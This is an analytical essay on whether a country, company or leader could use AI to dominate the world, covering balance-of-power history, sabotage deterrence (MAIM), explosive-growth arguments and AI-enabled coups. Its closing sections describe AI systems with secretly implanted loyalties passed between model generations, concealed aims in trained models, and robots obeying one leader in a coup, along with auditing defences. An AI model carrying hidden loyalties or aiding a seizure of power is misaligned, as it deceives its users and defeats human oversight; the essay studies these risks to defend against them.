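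Scholars developed balance-of-power theory mostly from European history, so European cases cannot show whether it holds elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other times and places, from the Assyrian empire in the ninth century BCE to East Asia in the nineteenth century CE. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth counted a group of states as dominated if one member had political and military control over most of it. They write that the outcome in their cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

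Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why balancing fails. Each state hopes that others will bear the burden of resistance. Some join the stronger side for a share of the gains, and the rising power can bribe others to stay out. It may also be unclear which state is the most dangerous, so an alliance against one helps another to dominate. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. The last of them, Qi, had stood aside while Qin conquered the other five, and then surrendered almost without a fight.

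Some of these problems would be smaller in a race between the United States and China. Neither could expect anyone else to stop the other, though smaller countries might leave the work to China if the Americans were ahead. But large states on the edge of Europe, such as Russia and later the United States, repeatedly joined in to restore its balance of power, and a global balance has no outside power to restore it. Ancient states also often failed to unite even when they had decades to do so, and an intelligence explosion might give today's states only months. Unlike the states Qin conquered, however, today's rivals include nuclear powers, and they might be able to cripple the leader's main source of strength from a distance.

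### The threat of sabotage

A threatened state might not need allies if it could wreck the leader's AI project on its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

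"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state racing towards sole control of a superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it can control the AI, and the AI may destroy them if it can't. On this argument, rivals will sabotage the project before it is complete, and since every government can foresee this, none will attempt it. The sabotage would follow an "escalation ladder" that starts with spying and covert interference, rises through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, and ends with threats against targets unrelated to AI.

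Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither those countries nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union sounded out American officials about a strike on China's nuclear sites, but never carried it out. Still, a nuclear power may not respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Russia did not use them in June 2025 after Ukrainian drones destroyed several of its nuclear-capable bombers.

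The threat works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time and both sides understand roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack must also do lasting damage without starting a war that the attacker fears more than domination.

### Noticing a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that they will mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might mistake a rival's new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it, or overlook a new kind of model and do nothing.

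Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and the agency detects a real bid 90% of the time but falsely reports a bid in 10% of years without one. It would raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to stop a real bid.

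Arnold adds that the spying itself could cause a crisis. An intruder who can read a laboratory's files to judge its progress can also steal its research, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder intends.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would improve visibility. This is a reasonable defence of the proposals, but it is less reassuring about whether rivals would stop a leader, because they could still fail to notice its bid for dominance.

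Another problem is that the plan for inspections is circular, as *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a certain line, but without inspections they cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. They could threaten other targets instead, but that would look more like blackmail.

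### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no people involved. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a state can approach such a line in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. By contrast, a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Recent events support their objection. AI has been doing more and more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody could name the day this became a threat to China.

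Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a government might not know that its rival had automated AI research. That would be a much bigger problem for deterrence than vagueness about the response.

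Even a clear red line could fail if a recursion took only days or weeks, because rivals would have no time to respond. David Abecassis raised this objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. Davidson's model, which gives about a year, fits their reply. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could choose an earlier red line if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. An earlier line would be safer but would forbid more of the research that governments and companies want to do.

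### Doing lasting damage

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

But disruption may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good copy after an attack. They can also rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. In war games that the essay's author watched, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop either.

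Mutual sabotage would help the follower only if it delayed the leader more. If the leader is eight months ahead and each side delays the other by three months, the leader is still eight months ahead. The leader may well be better at sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that a side with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its opponents' AI development. The follower's best option might then be to use missiles or human agents, which do not require the best AI.

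Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds if the most advanced training took place at a handful of sites. Once training was complete, however, the leader could store the model on a few hard drives and run it in whichever data centres survived. A rival would therefore have to attack early, when the evidence of a threat was weakest.

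Rival states might do better with theft than with destruction. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defends MAIM counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. The thief would still need enough chips to keep up afterwards.

### Making the leader stop

A state might continue an AI project even if it expected sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. The state may as well keep going, then, and hope that the attack fails.

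Simple arithmetic shows how much extra punishment the threat needs. Let p be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the leader's gain if it fails, and C the extra cost of losing the project to sabotage rather than giving it up. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × G > p × C

If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, the leader will be deterred only if successful sabotage would cause it a loss greater than a ninth of what it would gain from world domination. At 50%, the loss must be greater than the gain. If the leader would lose nothing, any chance of completing the project makes the race worthwhile. A ninth of the value of world domination is presumably much more than the price of a data centre, so rivals would have to threaten something else the leader values. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion and warns that this kind of punishment is more likely to lead to war than sabotage aimed only at the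 project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know its intentions were hostile and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would keep racing against such resistance.

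The stronger measures could be catastrophic for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inaction would also be dangerous. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

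Much of this criticism shows that MAIM might not keep the peace, but not that a leader could safely ignore its rivals. If deterrence failed, the resulting war could ruin the leader before it dominated anyone. For the question of domination, the more serious objections are that rivals might not notice the bid and that sabotage might not delay the leader for long enough.

### What governments believe about the prize

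Rivals will take these risks only if they think a great deal is at stake. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its advantage for a long time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the same expectation drives the race.

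Mazarr thinks neither government holds such beliefs yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr finds this encouraging because he also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. But if it arrives more suddenly than he expects, the governments' lack of alarm becomes dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the United States might gain a decisive advantage simply because China did not understand what was happening.

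In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, whether or not it would give the winner a decisive advantage. If it would, and both governments know it, the follower has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, so the race makes a great-power war more likely. If it wouldn't, the main reason for racing disappears. The argument is strong when well-informed rivals race openly, but weaker when the leader hides its progress or expects to finish before anyone can respond.

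Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) instead starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The invented payoffs below show the difference, with the American payoff first. In the right-hand column, any sabotage also creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by two points.

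| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | With a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only China sabotages | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country gains a point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage and get one point each, instead of the three each would get if both cooperated. When they face a shared danger, each does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, but still does best by sabotaging if it expects sabotage. Cooperation is then stable only if each trusts the other.

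Root's results are similar. In the basic model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition usually helps players cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but it may not help here if the winner of one round can prevent the next. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that does not do what people want.

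A perfectly obedient AI would remove one of those dangers, and so remove a reason to cooperate. Governments confident that their AI would obey them might therefore race harder than governments that feared losing control of it. But the model is a way of checking the logic, and its conclusions depend on Root's assumptions about how much the two countries value growth, security and survival.

Frelinger and Mueller prefer to make a first-mover advantage less frightening. Their strategy is named after the Cold War idea that a country able to "ride out" an attack need not strike first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons. If both countries did this, each might have less to fear from coming second. Mazarr recommends similar measures and a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects.

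These measures would calm a race in which no decisive advantage is possible. If one is possible, they could help the leader gain it, because data centres that can survive sabotage leave rivals fewer ways to stop the project. The followers would need better defences to make up for this.

### Embargoes, coalitions and agreements

States can slow a rival in ways that are much less risky than attacking it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them since 2022. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year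 or more if it lost such access entirely.

If that forecast, which came from unnamed sources, is right, the United States has a great deal of leverage. But the United States is already ahead, so an American embargo could lengthen its lead, and China would need some equivalent to shorten it. AsiaOne reported that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. These controls would do little to slow the American companies, because their best models are ahead of China's and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

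China's control of raw materials is more useful. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It suspended the controls for a year after the United States agreed to relax some of its own trade measures. That was a real concession, but it concerned trade. A government that believed it was months away from dominating the world might accept a shortage of rare earths.

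A coalition could do more than China alone. American companies could not quickly replace what ASML and TSMC supply, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle stop them from supplying an American project that frightened them. But Taiwan relies on American military protection, the Netherlands is an American ally, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The countries best placed to restrain the United States therefore have strong reasons to stay on its side, much like the states that joined the stronger power in Kaufman and colleagues' cases.

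The leader could also reduce rivals' fear by sharing its AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy paper with seven options, one of which is a US-led consortium, including China, that would pool computing power and jointly govern a superintelligence. This would go much further than letting other countries use an American model over the internet, which the Americans could stop at any time. The paper leaves open whether a decisive advantage is achievable and whether states can suppress a rival's programme, and it recommends that the United States prepare for several outcomes.

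An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. MIRI would apply the limit much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the number anyone may gather in one place, because outsiders can observe factories and large data centres far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. This limit would delay the benefits of advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, because some contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

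Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary governments would accept limits only if they could detect and stop violations. An agreement might therefore still depend on the threat of sabotage. But it would let inspectors count chips, and the leader would have to break a public promise before it could begin a bid for dominance. Rivals would then have a much clearer reason to act, and probably more time to do so.

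## Whether one country could outgrow the rest without fighting

A country might surpass its rivals without attacking anyone, by producing more than they do. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading AI country, which he takes to be the United States or China, could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. His argument assumes AI that can do all mental work and, through robots, all physical work. Davidson calls the argument speculative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

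### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. As Buterin noted, steady growth of this kind keeps their relative sizes the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and would still be if both grew by 3% a year for a century.

Davidson expects growth to keep speeding up once a country can turn its output into more workers. Today, a factory owner who buys twice as many machines needs more people to run them, and the extra output doesn't create more people. If robots ran the machines, extra output would pay for extra robots, which would produce more output. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, describes a similar process in history. For thousands of years, more output meant more people, who produced more and had more new ideas, so growth sped up. That stopped in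 the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

An invented example shows what acceleration does to a small lead. Let an economy's output Y grow at the rate

dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²

An economy of size 1 then grows at 10% a year, and one of size 10 at 100% a year. If an economy starts at size Y₀, its output after t years is

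Y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × Y₀ × t)

The table compares an economy that starts at 1 with another that starts at 0.8.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The smaller economy follows the same path two and a half years later. That delay stays constant, but the ratio between the two economies grows as growth speeds up. In a note to the version in Forethought's newsletter, Davidson uses more realistic figures. A country that starts 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both eventually double their output every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

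The gap closes again if the leader has to stop growing. The equation gives infinite output at year 10, which is impossible because factories need land, metals and energy. Suppose these limit each economy to an output of 100. The leader reaches that limit at year 9.9, when it is 26 times as large as the follower. By year 12 it is only five times as large, and at year 12.4 the two are equal. If the limit were 10, the leader would never be more than 3.5 times as large as the follower.

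It is also unclear whether growth would keep accelerating. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government figures on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With 2017 production methods, the economy could double in about a year, or in somewhat less than two years if construction time is included. A more technical study, *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time if factories adopt methods that suit robots.

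These rates are enormous, but each is constant, so a head start keeps the leader ahead by a fixed ratio. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival will always be four times as large. An eight-month lead would make it only 1.6 times as large, and it would need a lead of more than six and a half years to reach 99% of their combined output. Binder expects new technology to speed up growth after a few doublings, but he also estimates that today's economy, which has few robots, would need several years to double its overall production for the first time. A country with an eight-month lead would therefore have made little progress toward that first doubling when its rival started.

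### Trade, equipment and copying

In the invented example, each economy grows by itself, but real countries trade, and a group that trades freely can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading, the others could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

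He thinks AI could get the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise from 25% to about 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and its long lead in industry never brought it near half of world output. Other countries copied its machines, and the American economy overtook it in the 1870s.

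A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, but they would lose their majority without Australia, which produces 1.5%. Members might also worry that part of the bloc would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can then do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. But an alliance of independent governments is not a single actor, even if it outgrows everyone else.

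Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreign equipment. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. Recovering from that would take 37 years at 3% growth, 19 months for an economy that doubled every year, and about seven weeks for one that doubled every month. A very fast-growing leader might therefore accept the loss, use the threat of a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. This reasoning applies only to a leader that is already growing very fast. At the beginning, the leader would need foreign machines most and would take longest to recover from losing them.

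Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology developed elsewhere. AI might spread technology even more widely, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. For example, American companies could earn a lot by selling AI to German manufacturers. The AI would tell German workers how to build robots in their factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany.

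The American government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose money and Chinese ones might take their customers. Each sale makes both the buyer and the seller richer while teaching the buyer's country something about the technology. To get the largest possible share of world output, a government would have to forbid deals that made its own people better off. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would do this to other democracies. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In his view, the most likely version is a group of American allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

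In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth. A government that can order its companies not to sell would at least find it easier to keep its technology at home.

### Whether a small country could do it

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson is too cautious. In the comments under the essay, he argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or embargoed it. He was sure years would be enough and thought months might be.

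His main reason is that people copy technology at human speed. Suppose a rival's engineers need a year to take apart a new robot and build their own. If the leader is advancing 100 times as fast as normal, it will make a century of normal progress in that year, and the copy will be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that copying should be easier than inventing because it starts from a finished product.

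Davidson had assumed that Germany could use American AI, or Chinese AI that was a little worse, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would have a superintelligence for months or years. Davidson then accepted that German companies using Chinese AI six months behind the leader's might well be too slow, although they could catch up later if software progress slowed while industry still had years of growth ahead.

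Kokotajlo used Israel as his example of a small country, with a six-month lead over the United States. He first gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but withdrew this version because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. He then supposed that Israel had a superintelligence and that the United States needed another six months to build one. In this version, Israel would convert its factories to make robots, earn vast sums from software, medicines and films, and spend the money on raw materials.

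Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. To overtake everyone else combined in six months, it would have to double its output every three and a half weeks, even if no other economy grew. Kokotajlo's target is easier, because he counts only the machines and factories that matter for further growth. But even those would probably have to multiply far faster than in Binder's estimates. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligences could achieve something this dramatic within three months at between 5% and 50%, perhaps by designing microscopic machines that build other things.

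Davidson also doubted that existing companies would cooperate. ASML could demand a large share of the profits because it could wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or hire its suppliers. Davidson thought hacking would fail because ASML keeps its secrets offline and in people's heads, and that replacing its factories would take months even with the suppliers' help. A leader only six months ahead could lose its lead in that time.

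Kokotajlo conceded that Israel would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. A small country that outgrew the rest might therefore only postpone the fighting.

A company would start from an even smaller base. Davidson supposes that one company has the only frontier AI and $1 trillion worth of buildings and machines, and that competitors will catch up in nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth, so to overtake it in time, the company would have to double its buildings and machines every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected doublings soon after human-level AI arrives to take about a year. Readers persuaded him to start the scenario later, when the company's AI would be much better, and he came to think success more plausible, though he would still bet against it.

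### Energy and materials in space

Space could remove the limit that lets followers catch up. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected much of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Davidson suggests that this could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, its rivals could copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output would get only 60% of the new resources, or would arrive first and take nearly all of them.

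*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that arriving first could be decisive. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun. The first panels would power machines that mine asteroids to make more panels. In this example, a rival that noticed a $500 million project four years after it began would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The essay estimates that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, and gives about a 20% chance that someone could hide the early stages for a while.

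One reader objected that the necessary technology is as far from today's as a modern battery factory is from a medieval blacksmith's shop. Developing it quickly would take a project larger than the Apollo programme, and such a project would be very hard to hide. Davidson commented that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader might gain a decisive advantage before space mattered.

The first country to expand into space would also struggle to keep others out. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) concludes that filling Earth's orbit with debris probably wouldn't stop rivals from launching spacecraft beyond it. The law is less of an obstacle to the first country. According to The Space Review, countries disagree on how the Outer Space Treaty's principles apply to mining, and the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on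 it.

### What today's figures can test

With ordinary differences in growth, one country would take a very long time to outgrow the rest. If the American economy grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the United States would need about 57 years to reach half of world output. Davidson's argument therefore depends on AI producing much faster growth than countries have had in recent history.

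Investment in AI is already large. The White House report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026) calculates that AI-related investment added 1.3% to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although China's government spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. These figures reflect what investors expect more than what AI has achieved, because building a data centre adds to a country's output even if the data centre never makes anyone more productive.

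Productivity figures are also a poor test, because they respond slowly to new technology. The Council attributes much of the 1990s productivity gain to technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. More importantly, people still do most physical work, so current figures can't show what would happen if robots replaced them. The Council leaves human-level AI out of its analysis. Even for more limited AI, the forecasts it collects range from about a 1% gain in output to a 45% gain, mostly over ten years. To test Davidson's argument, we would need to know how quickly automated factories can build more automated factories, and whether countries that import AI grow as fast as the country that makes it.

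### When wealth becomes control

A country with 99% of world output could buy many governments' cooperation and deny the others its best machines, medicines and AI, but it would not necessarily govern any of them. Winter-Levy made his North Korea point to Davidson, arguing that a poor state with nuclear weapons could still refuse the leading country's orders. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic advantage would also bring a technological one, which would probably at some point let the leading country destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

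In their conversation for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. Thirty years is about how long an economy now takes to double. But economic size is a poor measure of technology. By this rule the United States, whose economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, would be more than a century ahead. The rule works only if the leader grew by inventing better technology. In Binder's calculation, the leader grows by building more factories of the same kind, which would give it more weapons but not better ones.

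More weapons could still weaken deterrence. Suppose an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, as in Pimpale's example. If the leader's economy were 100 times as large as the rival's and both spent the same share of their output, the leader could buy ten interceptors for every missile the rival bought. The rival would see the interceptors being deployed and could try to respond.

A nuclear-armed rival would struggle to stop the economic growth that paid for the leader's defences. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's survival is in immediate danger, and few people would believe a government that threatened nuclear war because another country was building factories on its own land. In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy accepted that deterrence does not end coercion. A leader that had outgrown everyone would still fail Pimpale's test for a decisive advantage as long as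 a poor nuclear state could keep its AI laboratory open. But that laboratory might have less than 1% of the leader's computing power, and the leader could spend years building defences against the missiles that protected the laboratory.

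## Whether a company or a leader could get past their own government

Before a company or a president could dominate the world, they would have to take control of their own state or leave it unable to stop them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly described three ways the race to superintelligence could end. In one, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Destroying other people's chips is a crime, so even that company would have to deal with a government.

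In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI. The new ruler would gain an army, nuclear weapons and authority over every AI company in the country. Nobody at home could arrest them, but they would still have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents.

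### Why a coup needs so many people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever they expect the others to do. He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side tends to win, and an election, which the more popular side wins.

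Soldiers who hear that a coup has begun can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Suppose every officer will join a coup they think is more likely than not to succeed. If they all put the chance at 40%, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if a broadcast persuades them it is 60%, they all join and it succeeds, even though the plotters have no more guns. This is why plotters often seize the main radio station. In August 1991, the Soviet plotters lost control of the news coverage on the first evening, when state television showed Boris Yeltsin denouncing them from the top of a tank.

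Public support for democracy may offer less protection against coups than one would hope. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once predicted that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, but now considers that reasoning wrong. Coups are rare in established democracies mainly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

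A company's leader would struggle to win this kind of contest because officers are not used to obeying company leaders. AI could help the leader by replacing the officers or changing what they believe. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the full report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three dangers: AI staff loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

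### AI staff who are loyal to one leader

In Gultasli's 2026 interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson pointed out that soldiers must refuse illegal orders and civil servants can delay doubtful ones. An AI trained for complete obedience would neither refuse nor delay such orders.

A democracy could end up with such AI without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario in Forethought's report, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state is also commander-in-chief and insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. This could matter even if the army automated only some of its forces, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to win a coup when they could keep the others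 from intervening.

One objection is that armies are cautious and would test such robots for years, but according to the report, competition or the threat of war could cut the testing short. It is also hard to decide which orders the robots should obey, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. Robots that obeyed every doubtful order could help carry out a coup, but refusing all such orders would make them little use in a war.

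Machines might also protect a democracy better than soldiers do. In Singh's account, plotters win by convincing soldiers that resistance is hopeless, but a robot trained to defend the legal government would not change sides just because it heard that everyone else had. Automation could therefore make coups easier or harder, depending on whose orders the machines follow. Assuming that an AI does what its controller wants does not settle whose orders it will follow, because people can disagree about who its controller is.

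Forethought's report recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI for a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officials, and perhaps from a court. Companies could also write limits into their contracts with the government, so that the government could not change those limits alone.

In 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A company can evidently refuse, but the government can punish it and look for another supplier. The company's limits on use would hold only if the other suppliers insisted on them too.

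### Loyalties hidden inside the AI

An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Leaders of AI companies are best placed to create one. Forethought's report imagines a chief executive who has replaced the engineers with obedient AI. The executive tells this AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, each generation passes that loyalty on to the next, and the army eventually buys weapons controlled by one of these later AIs.

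A government official or a foreign agent could try the same thing. In October 2026, OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). No sign has emerged that this person tried to change a model, but the case shows that foreign governments may already be trying to get inside the leading companies.

Building a secret loyalty into a leading AI model would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. The work also takes enough technical effort that colleagues would probably notice. According to the report, both obstacles will probably shrink as AI becomes more capable and takes over the engineers' work.

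Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve as well. Auditors also have an advantage over people hunting human spies, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so catching one copy betraying its users exposes them all. But auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to it.

Forethought's report proposes letting auditors inspect the model's internals, the data that trained it and the code that produced the data. It also suggests dividing training among separate teams, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that people can tell if anyone has altered it. The security rules would have to apply even to the chief executive. Most of these measures rely on human employees watching one another, so the report recommends keeping people in charge of different stages of the work even after AI could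 do all of it. That would slow research, and a company in a close race might be reluctant to accept the delay.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

Companies already use their models for months before releasing them, and they restrict the most dangerous abilities. As AI replaces researchers, fewer people will need access to the best models. Davidson told Gultasli that a few hundred or a few thousand people might control an enormously powerful technology that the rest of society knew little about.

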